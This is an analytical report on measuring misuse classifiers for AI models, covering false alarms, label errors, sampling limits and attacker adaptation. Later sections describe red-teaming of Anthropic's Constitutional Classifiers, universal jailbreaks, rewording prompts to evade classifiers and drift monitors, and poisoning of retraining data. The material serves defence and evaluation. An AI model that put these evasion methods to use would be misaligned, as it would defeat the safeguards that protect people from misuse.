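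Their false-positive figures also suggest label errors. The probe flagged 5.44% of benign conversations but 10.8% of benign chunks, even though a conversation gives it many more chances for a false alarm. This is because about half of the benign chunks come from conversations that also contain harmful chunks. The probe flagged 21.0% of these benign chunks, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly benign conversations.

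When the team read some of the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many seemed harmful, so the labels may have been wrong. The probe's memory could also keep its score high after a harmful request, even if the model then refuses. The team doesn't say how many flags each explanation accounts for. The 0.8% figure is more relevant for innocent users, but the 21% figure matters if the company wants to let a safe reply through after a harmful request.

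Labelling chunks separately did help. In a matched comparison on finding harmful requests, a probe trained on chunk labels had a restricted AUC, measured as before, of 0.900, and one trained on a single label per conversation had 0.641. The second probe was slightly better at identifying which conversations contained harm, so a test on whole conversations would have favoured it. It could apparently recognise a harmful conversation without learning which part was harmful.

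### False alarms in ordinary use

Anthropic tested its classifiers on traffic from its own users, which avoids estimating false alarms from an unrepresentative benchmark. The original Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and Constitutional Classifiers++ had a refusal rate of 0.05%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is an increase and the second is a rate.

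If misuse is rare, a refusal rate of 0.05% means at most about 0.05% of benign exchanges were refused. This rate doesn't measure recall. Anthropic also had human testers try attacks to look for missed misuse.

Reflection AI tested the Iris probe on SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, some more than a million tokens long. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 of the 3,217 benign sessions (0.56%). At the 1% setting, it flagged three.

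The rate fell because the validation conversations were harder to classify than ordinary coding sessions. Many involve security work, which resembles misuse and gets fairly high scores that few ordinary coding sessions reach. Thresholds set on the easier Dolly prompts had the opposite result.

The overall rate depends on the mix of traffic. Let h be the share of difficult conversations, and suppose the probe flags 5% of these and 0.56% of the rest:

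overall rate = 5% × h + 0.56% × (1 − h)

The overall rate is about 1% if one conversation in ten is difficult, and about 2.8% if half are. The 0.56% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for people who write ordinary software, but not for a company whose customers mostly do security work.

A difficult calibration set can also cause the classifier to miss more misuse. If nearly all traffic is ordinary coding, the company could lower the threshold, catch more misuse and still flag fewer than 5% of users. But most of the additional false alarms might then involve security professionals.

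Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on single requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. At the same 5% setting, it caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of 750 benign security requests. The harmful and benign requests come from different parts of the benchmark, so differences in style could have made them easier to separate. Three LLM judges had an overall AUC similar to the probe's but did better at low false-positive rates. The probe had a large lead on long agent conversations, which made up most of its training data, but not on these short requests.

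The LLM judges also raised fewer false alarms than the probe on the coding sessions, flagging at most 0.09% of them at the 5% setting. The judges read each session as a whole, while the probe checked every token and so had many more chances to make a mistake.

### Legitimate users who get flagged

A low average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of benign requests, and all of the flagged ones come from biologists, who send 1% of benign requests. The classifier then flags 5% of the biologists' benign requests.

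Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that such groups exist. Diverted biology requests fell by 85%, which means that most of the requests diverted earlier in its tests were ones Anthropic later decided to allow. The safety margin was deliberate, so not all of these diversions were classifier mistakes, but the effect on biologists was much the same whether the rule or the classifier caused them.

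Successful appeals are more direct evidence of mistakes about individual users. Roughly one appeal in nine or ten succeeded in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's figures. Users with a good case were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all bans may be lower. But some innocent users may have opened a new account or moved to another company instead of appealing. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the overturned bans began with a classifier's flag.

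### What outsiders can check

To judge a deployed classifier, an outsider would need to know where its data came from, whether related or older examples leaked into the test, how it handles difficult benign cases and how often it raises false alarms in use. The two most detailed accounts include some of this information.

| Information | Gemini probes | Iris Cyber Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Types of prompt described, with real traffic from two Google products | Four sources, with the number of conversations from each |
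| Separation of related items | Long attacks that matched training requests removed | Related conversations kept in one split |
| Split by date | None described | None described |
| Difficult benign cases | 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer conversations flagged | 5.7% of CyberSecEval's benign security requests flagged |
| False alarms on recorded real use | 0.7% of short coding prompts | 0.56% of coding sessions |
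| False alarms after deployment | Not reported | Not reported |

Both teams checked for leakage between related examples and tested difficult benign cases, which many of the academic papers in the earlier sections did not do. The main gaps are in testing on later data and measuring errors after deployment. Anthropic's refusal rates come closest to measuring those errors, but they don't show which refusals were wrong.

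A company can check a deployed classifier by having people review a random sample of live conversations, both flagged and unflagged. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current traffic, simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents among its checks on the system that monitors its internal AI agents. That system starts with activation probes and passes cases on to a model-based reviewer, but it looks for misbehaviour by the models, not by users.

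Outsiders can learn more if a company lets them switch the classifiers off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with several combinations of safeguards. With the biological classifiers disabled, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. With all production safeguards on, as an ordinary user would encounter them, every version refused. The classifiers therefore probably caused most of the refusals on that task.

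After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. The testers had access from 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. This kind of access can show how much a company relies on its classifiers for a particular task. To measure false alarms, testers would also need access to benign traffic, including the conversations of people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse.

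## Where misuse labels come from and how few there are

A classifier's measured recall and false-positive rate can't be more accurate than the labels in its test set. Malware and traffic researchers can usually label examples without reading each one, but developers of misuse classifiers need a person or a language model to apply a written policy to each text. They also have few real cases of misuse.

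### Votes, schedules and policies

Malware researchers mostly rely on VirusTotal for labels. It scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines but doesn't give an overall verdict, so researchers count how many engines flag a file as malicious and choose a threshold (*MH-1M*, 2025). In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled 3.2 million files this way. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated engines detected it, and benign if no engine detected it at least 30 days after it was first submitted. They discarded the files in between.

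Waiting to label files gives antivirus companies time to learn about new malware. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine missed at first. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) treats labels as stable after about a year.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues report in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that waiting isn't enough on its own. They had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Individual engines kept changing their verdicts, and more than half of the changes reversed the next day. Combining votes helped much more. Requiring two votes instead of one to call a file malicious cut the share of files that ever changed label from 41.6% to 3.1%. But a stable label can still be wrong, and some engines agree so closely that their votes are partly redundant.

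Traffic researchers who simulate attacks know when each attack ran and which machines took part, so they label the traffic by time and address. This can go wrong even in a controlled network. Besides the labelling errors in CICIDS2017 described earlier, Engelen and colleagues found that the published attack times were too imprecise to reproduce the dataset's labels. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports that practitioners often treat such labels as ground truth and rarely verify them. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) points out that traffic recorded on a real network may contain attacks that nobody noticed, so researchers can't be certain that any of it is benign.

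To label misuse, an annotator or language model reads a prompt or response and decides whether it breaks a policy. For some datasets, developers instead ask a person or model to write harmful prompts, then label the results harmful based on that instruction, without reviewing them. These labels rarely become more accurate over time, because a company seldom learns what a user did with an answer.

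Labels with the same name can also mean different things. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) combined about 6,000 prompts from four sources. "Malicious" meant a harmful instruction in one source and a prompt injection in two others. Seven open models answered the prompts, and an LLM judge decided whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses were harmful, mostly because the models gave safe answers to malicious prompts.

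The choice of label greatly affects a guard model's score. Measured against the response labels, WildGuard had 83.9% recall and 6.0% precision when it read only the prompts, and 73.5% recall and 50.1% precision when it also read the responses. Many of the prompts counted as false alarms in the prompt-only test did ask for something harmful.

### How often people agree

Two annotators can agree on most cases and still disagree about much of the misuse. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same sample of 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and their labels matched on 92.6%. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93 pairs, little more than half of the 171 that at least one of them considered harmful.

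Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates of "harmful" and "safe". Both called most pairs safe, so pₑ was high, at 0.779, and kappa was 0.66.

Other studies have found both higher and lower agreement. In *SalamahBench*, people labeled Arabic safety prompts, and in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rated the harm in models' answers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) chose borderline prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people, such as pity and stereotyping. Judging those harms also depends on interpretation, though they aren't misuse.

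| Study | Material | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| *SalamahBench* | Arabic safety prompts | 0.82–0.89 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Models' answers to text and images | 0.80 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Responses to mixed prompts | 0.66 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Borderline prompts | 0.55 |
| *DisaBench* | Responses about disability | 0.31 |

(Alpha is a similar measure to kappa. The studies used different scales and mixes of cases, so small differences mean little.)

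Even high agreement between annotators leaves many doubtful labels in a large dataset. For SalamahBench, two people labeled the same 500 prompts, then a single annotator labeled each of the other 10,254. At the disagreement rates in the first sample, a second annotator would have disagreed with several hundred of those labels.

Leaving out disputed cases can distort the results. In DisaBench, 17.5% of the responses on which annotators agreed were harmful. After another person settled the 143 disputed cases, the share for the whole set rose to 23.6%.

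Label errors also limit how low a false-positive rate anyone can measure. If one in 100 "benign" test cases is really misuse, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. To show a rate of 0.1%, developers would need to recheck the apparent false alarms by hand.

### Errors by LLM judges

LLM judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Mishra and colleagues' judge matched one annotator on 95.4% of pairs and the other on 92.6%. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people gave the same rating to models' reasoning 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for pairs of people, though the sample had only 80 cases. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge disagreed with human hate-speech labels on 13.6% of one set of texts and 12.4% of another.

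A judge's overall error rate doesn't show whether it tends to label safe responses unsafe or miss unsafe ones. In a check of 500 responses in *SARSteer* (2025), the judge labeled 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe but missed only three of 186 unsafe ones. A sensitive topic often triggered these false positives, as it does with some probes and guard models. A classifier trained on the judge's labels could learn the same mistake.

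*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o-mini. People checked 100 responses that this judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They disagreed with one of the "unsafe" labels and 13 of the "safe" ones. The paper concludes that its reported rates of harm are slightly too low, but the size of the error depends on how common harm is. Suppose a judge with these error rates calls 5% of all responses unsafe. The true share would be

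0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.13 ≈ 0.17

or more than three times the reported share. This calculation assumes that the 100 "safe" responses were typical, and with a sample that small, the true error rate could easily be 7% or 20%.

A judge that does well on ordinary text may fail on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on adversarial attacks, they were on average only slightly better than chance and greatly overestimated how often the attacks succeeded. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice and often contradict one another. Developers therefore need to check a judge against human judgments on the kind of text it will label.

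### Harm that someone could act on

HarmBench, the source of many of the harmful requests in earlier sections, also includes an automatic method for labelling a model's answers. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that this method had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. If those 40 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share meeting the stricter test is about 2% to 20%.

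The other 37 labels weren't necessarily wrong, because an answer can break a policy without giving anyone usable help. But the choice of test could change a classifier's recall. If a classifier flagged 35 of the 40 answers, its recall would be 87.5% by HarmBench's labels. By the stricter test, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the three actionable answers it missed.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked only answers already labelled harmful, so their audit doesn't measure how much actionable harm HarmBench's scheme misses.

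### When the text does not determine the label

Some labels depend on facts that aren't in the text. Arp and colleagues found this in VulDeePecker's shortened code snippets, where the missing buffer size could decide whether the code was safe. Similarly, the text of a request to scan a network for unpatched servers may not show whether it came from the network's administrator or an intruder.

Suppose 1,000 people, 950 defenders and 50 attackers, send exactly this request. A classifier that reads only the text must treat them all the same. Flagging everyone causes 950 false alarms, and flagging no one misses 50 attackers. In general, if a share p of the people who send a given text intend to misuse the answer, no text-only classifier can have an error rate on that text below the smaller of p and 1 − p. More training data or a larger model won't change this limit. The company would need other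 information, such as the account's history or proof that the user works for the network's owner.

People can often label these cases consistently if they have the context. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators judged whether the difference in context between paired cases should change the right action. They agreed on 89.5% of 3,070 pairs. Annotators can't make this kind of judgement from a dataset of single prompts.

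*Paved with True Intents* had annotators write what they thought each user wanted. Replacing the original labels with the new human labels raised the classifiers' mean F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822. The annotators still had to infer intent from the prompt, so they couldn't have distinguished an administrator from an intruder who wrote the same words.

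Malware has disputed cases too. A remote-control program can be used for technical support or for spying, and antivirus companies differ over how readily to flag doubtful software. *LAMDA* (2025) documents Android apps whose labels changed between malicious and benign over time. Datasets like EMBER2024 look more clear-cut partly because their developers discarded ambiguous files.

Malware researchers, however, can often test what a file does. Zhu and colleagues ran ransomware samples on isolated virtual machines to confirm that the samples still performed malicious actions. Harm from a chatbot's answer usually happens outside the conversation, and the company that runs the chatbot may never learn of it.

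### Reviewing only flagged conversations

In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier flagged 90 of the 100 misuse cases and about 10,000 benign conversations. Suppose reviewers read everything it flagged and make no mistakes. The company then knows precision is 0.9%, but it doesn't know recall, because nobody has read the other 9.99 million conversations. If it assumes they are all benign, it will calculate a recall of 100% instead of 90%.

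Training on the reviewed cases can carry the problem over to the next classifier. If the current one misses requests in Zulu, the confirmed misuse will include none in Zulu. The new classifier won't learn to detect them, and a test set drawn from the same cases won't reveal the gap.

Malware researchers find some cases they had missed when updated antivirus engines rescan old files. An AI company could likewise run a newer classifier on stored conversations, but it would still overlook any misuse that both the old and new classifiers miss.

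Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is the most direct check, but only 10 of the 9.99 million are misuse, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none.

Finding no misuse in that sample says very little about recall. If a share q of unflagged conversations are misuse, the chance that n random ones contain no misuse is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest q that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

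(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. With n = 10,000, the upper limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed cases among 9.99 million conversations. At that limit, recall would be 90/(90 + 3,000), or about 3%, although the actual recall is 90%.

Just to show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 333,000 unflagged conversations without finding any misuse. At one minute each, this would take one person nearly three years of full-time work.

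Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the estimate, just as a classifier's false alarms inflate an estimate of the base rate. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 benign conversations as misuse, the estimate from the sample would be about 10,000 missed cases instead of 10.

### Better ways to find missed cases

A company can concentrate its reviewers on the unflagged conversations with the highest scores. This is called score-stratified sampling. Suppose that eight of the ten missed cases are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, and reviewers read 5,000 from that group and 5,000 from the rest. On average, they will find two cases in the high-scoring group. The estimate for all unflagged conversations is

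missed cases ≈ N₁k₁/n₁ + N₂k₂/n₂

where N is the size of each group, n the number read and k the number of misuse cases found. With two cases in the high-scoring group and none in the other, the estimate is 20,000 × 2/5,000 + 0, or eight.

This method finds real examples, but it works well only if the classifier gives missed misuse higher scores than most benign traffic. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 6,000 missed cases among the low-scoring conversations. Some classifiers give attacks very low scores. In *Beyond AUROC*, HiddenDetect's AUC for one family of jailbreaks on Llama-3 was 0.09, which means that benign prompts usually scored higher than these attacks. Reviewers who read only high-scoring conversations would have found few of these attacks.

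User reports don't depend on the classifier's score. If the company confirms 20 reported cases of misuse and the classifier had flagged 15 of them, the classifier's estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. This estimate assumes the classifier detects reported cases about as well as unreported ones. A scam victim may file a report, but a person who gets help making a weapon probably won't, so reports can measure recall much better for some kinds of misuse than for others.

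The company can also plant test cases whose labels it already knows. If it plants 1,000 and the classifier flags 900, it can estimate recall on such cases to within about two percentage points. The result applies to real misuse only if the planted cases resemble it. The Iris Cyber Probe did better on synthetic conversations than on those from deployment, so planting synthetic ones would have overstated its recall.

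### How scarcity leads to shortcuts

If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a developer would have to read about 100 million random conversations to find 1,000 real cases. Traffic researchers also lack examples of some attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. Of the 1.7 million flows left, 104 were web attacks and 11 were Heartbleed attacks. But traffic researchers can run an attack tool again and record what it does, while developers of misuse classifiers often have a language model make up the messages an attacker would write.

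Synthetic examples have clear labels but may not be realistic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* describes the same trade-off for simulated traffic. The risk of a shortcut is greatest when only the misuse examples are synthetic, because the label then also indicates who wrote each example.

Suppose a developer combines 5,000 harmful prompts written by a language model with 5,000 benign prompts from real users. One style of phrasing appears in 90% of the synthetic prompts and 2% of the real ones. A classifier that detects only this style will have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on a random test split. If real attackers write like other users, the classifier's recall in deployment will be 2%. It will also flag harmless text that users have copied from a chatbot. WildGuard's link between commands and harm is a milder example of such a pattern in largely synthetic data.

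Using the same model to write both harmful and benign prompts removes the simplest version of this shortcut. The model may still write the two kinds differently, for example by making every harmful request a command, so developers also need to match the form of the harmful and benign prompts.

Mishra and colleagues avoided one source of shortcuts by collecting harmful and safe responses from the same seven models. But Gemma models gave harmful responses 5.55% of the time, compared with 2.13% for Llama models, so recognising Gemma's style could still help a classifier slightly. The dataset also had only 1,535 harmful responses. For some classifiers, the team repeated the harmful training examples until they made up 20% of the data, so each appeared about six or seven times on average. This repetition makes it easier for a classifier to memorise their wording.

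A company with only a few real misuse cases may do better to save them for testing. But in the 10-million example, the 90 confirmed cases are the ones the classifier flagged, so testing the same classifier on them will give a recall of 100%.

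## What changes when attackers respond to the classifier

Better labels would give a company a more accurate estimate of recall on the day of the test. Recall could still fall afterwards, partly because some attackers notice when the classifier blocks them and try something else.

### Three reasons recall falls

If a classifier starts to miss more misuse than before, there are three possible causes:

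- Ordinary change in traffic. People ask about new products and events, or use the model for new kinds of work. Harmful requests change too, even if nobody is trying to avoid the classifier.
- New types of attack. Someone invents a jailbreak to get past a model's refusal training, and it spreads. The classifier misses it because its training data contained nothing similar.
- Adaptation. Attackers try variations against this particular classifier and keep the ones that pass.

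Testing on a held-out dataset can measure, at most, the effects of ordinary change and new attack types. The people who wrote the held-out prompts weren't responding to the classifier, so they couldn't pick the prompts it misses. Splitting the data by date, as TESSERACT did with malware, and testing on recorded conversations, like those used for the Iris Cyber Probe, have the same limit.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured a decline of this kind on prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the increase reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular, not adaptation to the detector.

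Adaptation could do much more damage, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If a classifier flags each new variation with independent probability R, the chance that at least one of k variations passes is

1 − Rᵏ

If a classifier has 99% recall and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent: similar prompts tend to fail together, which lowers that chance, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, some within hours of release.

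### What adaptation costs

Malware authors also adapt, but their programs must still run after they change them. Someone misusing an AI model can reword a request in seconds, so misuse might seem like a different kind of problem.

Rewording a harmful prompt is easy, but it doesn't always get the prompt past a classifier. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a language model rewrote 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, with the classifier's score as feedback, and only one prompt got past the classifier. An automated attack that used the classifier's weights succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts, but people who use a hosted chatbot normally can't see its classifiers' weights or scores. The rewording test was much smaller than planned, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

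An attacker also needs a useful answer, much as a malware author needs a working program. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that do less harm to the answers.

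Unlike many malware scanners, the company can read the whole conversation and the model's answer before the user receives it, and harmful help must appear somewhere in that exchange. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that uses this. When a model gives a harmful answer, the detector separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines it with ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm.

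They tried this on two types of automated attack absent from the training data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one type and 79% of the other. A detector that read only the prompt caught 10% and 14%, even though the team had retrained it regularly. On the main dataset, the prompt detector had higher recall, at 99.8% compared with 81.5% for a false-positive rate of 1%. Many of the jailbreaks that the other detector missed had failed to produce a harmful answer.

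Some cases can't be settled by reading a single exchange, but an attacker's attempts to adapt also leave evidence in the account. If the classifier has 99% recall and the attempts are independent, the attacker would trigger 99 flags on average before the first success.

AI misuse differs from malware mainly in how quickly and easily attackers can try something new. In both cases, they can change surface features but must keep whatever makes the attack work. A company gives up much of its advantage over attackers if its classifier uses only prompts.

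### Red-teaming the Constitutional Classifiers

Measuring how attackers adapt requires red-teaming, in which testers attack the classifier and respond to its decisions. For its first large test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject.

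Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. The test showed that a very strict classifier could withstand this much effort, but the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a company to use it.

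One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak came from an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day and the accumulated effort may both have contributed to these successes.

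The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker could work for longer than a week and wouldn't report a success.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

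| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final cascade with an activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Vulnerabilities per attempt fell by more than half from the first system to the second, which fits the argument for reading the answer in context. But the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the second would occur about one time in four. The same calculation for the first and last systems gives about one in seven. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the rewards and questions changed between tests.

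A system with a zero in the last column may still have universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system's result is still more useful than the first test's, because the final system refused only 0.05% of traffic. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

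### How attackers shape the data

Developers often reuse red-team prompts to train or test later classifiers. People write these prompts to beat a particular system under particular rules, so they aren't a random sample of misuse. In Anthropic's first test, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected details to score well.

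Anthropic's researchers later gave a random sample of the red-team prompts to a model without safety training. Only about 16% led to answers that met the grading threshold for harm. The researchers think the rate was low probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. A developer who labels all such prompts as misuse will train the classifier on many requests that produce little harmful help even without safeguards.

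Jailbreaks shared online are also a selected sample, because people promote the ones that work on current models. Piet and colleagues used archived votes from one website to simulate which jailbreaks people chose each day. The simulation produced 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset from only 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times with different harmful requests. A detector that has learned a template can recognise it in later months. Its high recall therefore partly reflects how often people reuse jailbreaks, or at least how often they are reused in the simulation.

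A collection can also reflect the interests of a single community. Another of their sources had 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks after they removed duplicates. They excluded 1,036 of these, all from one website, because most were long role-play stories written to get explicit content and wouldn't work with other requests. A classifier trained on the original collection could have learned to treat that style of fiction as a sign of a jailbreak.

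Splitting data by author prevents some of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising one person's habits. Their best probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks. But the attackers hadn't been responding to that probe, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks would get through if they adapted to it.

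### Shortcuts as temporary signals

A shortcut can be useful until attackers change their prompts. If many people copy a jailbreak from the same website or generate prompts with the same tool, a stock phrase can identify the attack even though the phrase is harmless. Piet and colleagues searched for a few such phrases and found 318 likely jailbreaks. Manual checks confirmed 223 of them. Antivirus companies use signatures of known malware in much the same way.

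The value of a signature depends on how much current misuse contains it, how rarely it appears in benign requests and how much it would cost attackers to remove it. A stock phrase usually costs nothing to remove. Suppose 60% of jailbreaks come from a tool that adds the same heading to every prompt. A classifier catches all of these by the heading and 30% of the other jailbreaks, so its recall is

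0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 30% = 72%

If the tool's author removes the heading and the classifier does no better on the tool's prompts than on the rest, recall drops to 30%. A test set collected before the change would still show 72% recall. The heading may remain useful against people with old copies of the tool, but a company that relies on it should also measure recall with the heading removed.

Peng and colleagues tested automatically written text-matching rules, which work like signatures. With one example of each attack strategy, the rules cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold. A retrained guard model was much more effective than the rules against variants of those attacks.

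### Detecting a change in scores

A company that can't label its traffic can still watch for changes in its classifier's scores. Leong tested a monitor that compares the most recent scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = maximum over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the earlier scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold calibrated on benign traffic.

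The experiment had 800 test conditions, combining four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each stream began with 500 benign prompts, followed by 300 from a different collection, mostly harmful. The monitor produced a validated alarm in 694 conditions (86.8%), meaning that it fired after the change and did not fire on a matching stream with no change. With windows of 100 scores, it fired about 40 prompts after the change on average. The other 106 conditions failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes, with the monitor firing too early, on the unchanged stream, or both.

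These alarms show that the scores changed, not necessarily that the classifier became less accurate. For one of the five changes, the software shortened every text to 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless surrounding text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still produced validated alarms in 143 of those 160 conditions.

The switch from benign to mostly harmful traffic was also far larger than a company would normally see. If a share m of traffic is replaced by something else, the underlying value of D can't exceed m. When misuse rises from one to 100 conversations in 100,000, D can therefore rise by only about 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from random variation between windows of 100 scores. In Leong's simulation of a constant low rate of shifted prompts, the monitor reached 80% detection only when those prompts made up about 20% of traffic.

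Ordinary changes in traffic can also trigger the monitor. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on benign traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Attackers who adapt successfully may not trigger an alarm, because their harmful prompts score like benign ones. Leong tested this with 22 prompts altered to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same few prompts, so they don't give a precise detection rate, but the reason for the failure is clear.

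Comparing two classifiers' scores can reveal some of these cases. In a larger set of 49 altered prompts that the targeted classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard's score differed enough to raise an alarm on 37. The comparison helps less if attackers adapt to both classifiers. In a separate small test, an attack aimed at two related classifiers got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

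### Rapid retraining

Once a company finds a new attack, it can retrain the classifier quickly. Peng and colleagues tested this with six attack strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful requests from one successful example of each strategy. The team then fine-tuned a guard model on these attacks and on ordinary prompts from WildChat.

Across three chat models, the attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for strategies the team had seen and more than 15-fold for new variants of them. The retrained guard refused few additional benign prompts, but those prompts also came from WildChat, so false alarms might be more common on other traffic. The researchers chose the variants themselves and didn't adapt them to the retrained guard, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't measure how well the guard would stop attackers who adapt to it.

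Retraining a classifier on its own decisions avoids the need for new human labels. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on a month of human-labelled data, then retrained it every week on its own labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its recall over the whole period was 99.7%, the same as with human labels and higher than the 95.8% without retraining.

Self-training worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most new ones correctly. If the detector misses a completely new attack, it labels the attack benign and then trains on that wrong label. Self-training also needs enough human labels at the start. With only one week of them, it gave 97.5% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the 98.0% without retraining.

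Someone must therefore find the attacks that the classifier misses. Piet and colleagues' second detector, which tests suspected jailbreaks on other requests, caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that the retrained detector had missed. A company could have people review what the second detector flags and add the confirmed jailbreaks to the next training set.

The benefit of retraining depends on how quickly the company responds to new jailbreaks. Suppose attackers need f days to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the company needs r days to discover it and retrain. The system is vulnerable for a share r/(f + r) of the time. If f is 30 days, the system is vulnerable half the time when the company takes 30 days to respond, and about 9% of the time when it takes three. The company still has to check the new training data, even if that slows retraining, because attackers can poison it,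 as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison*.
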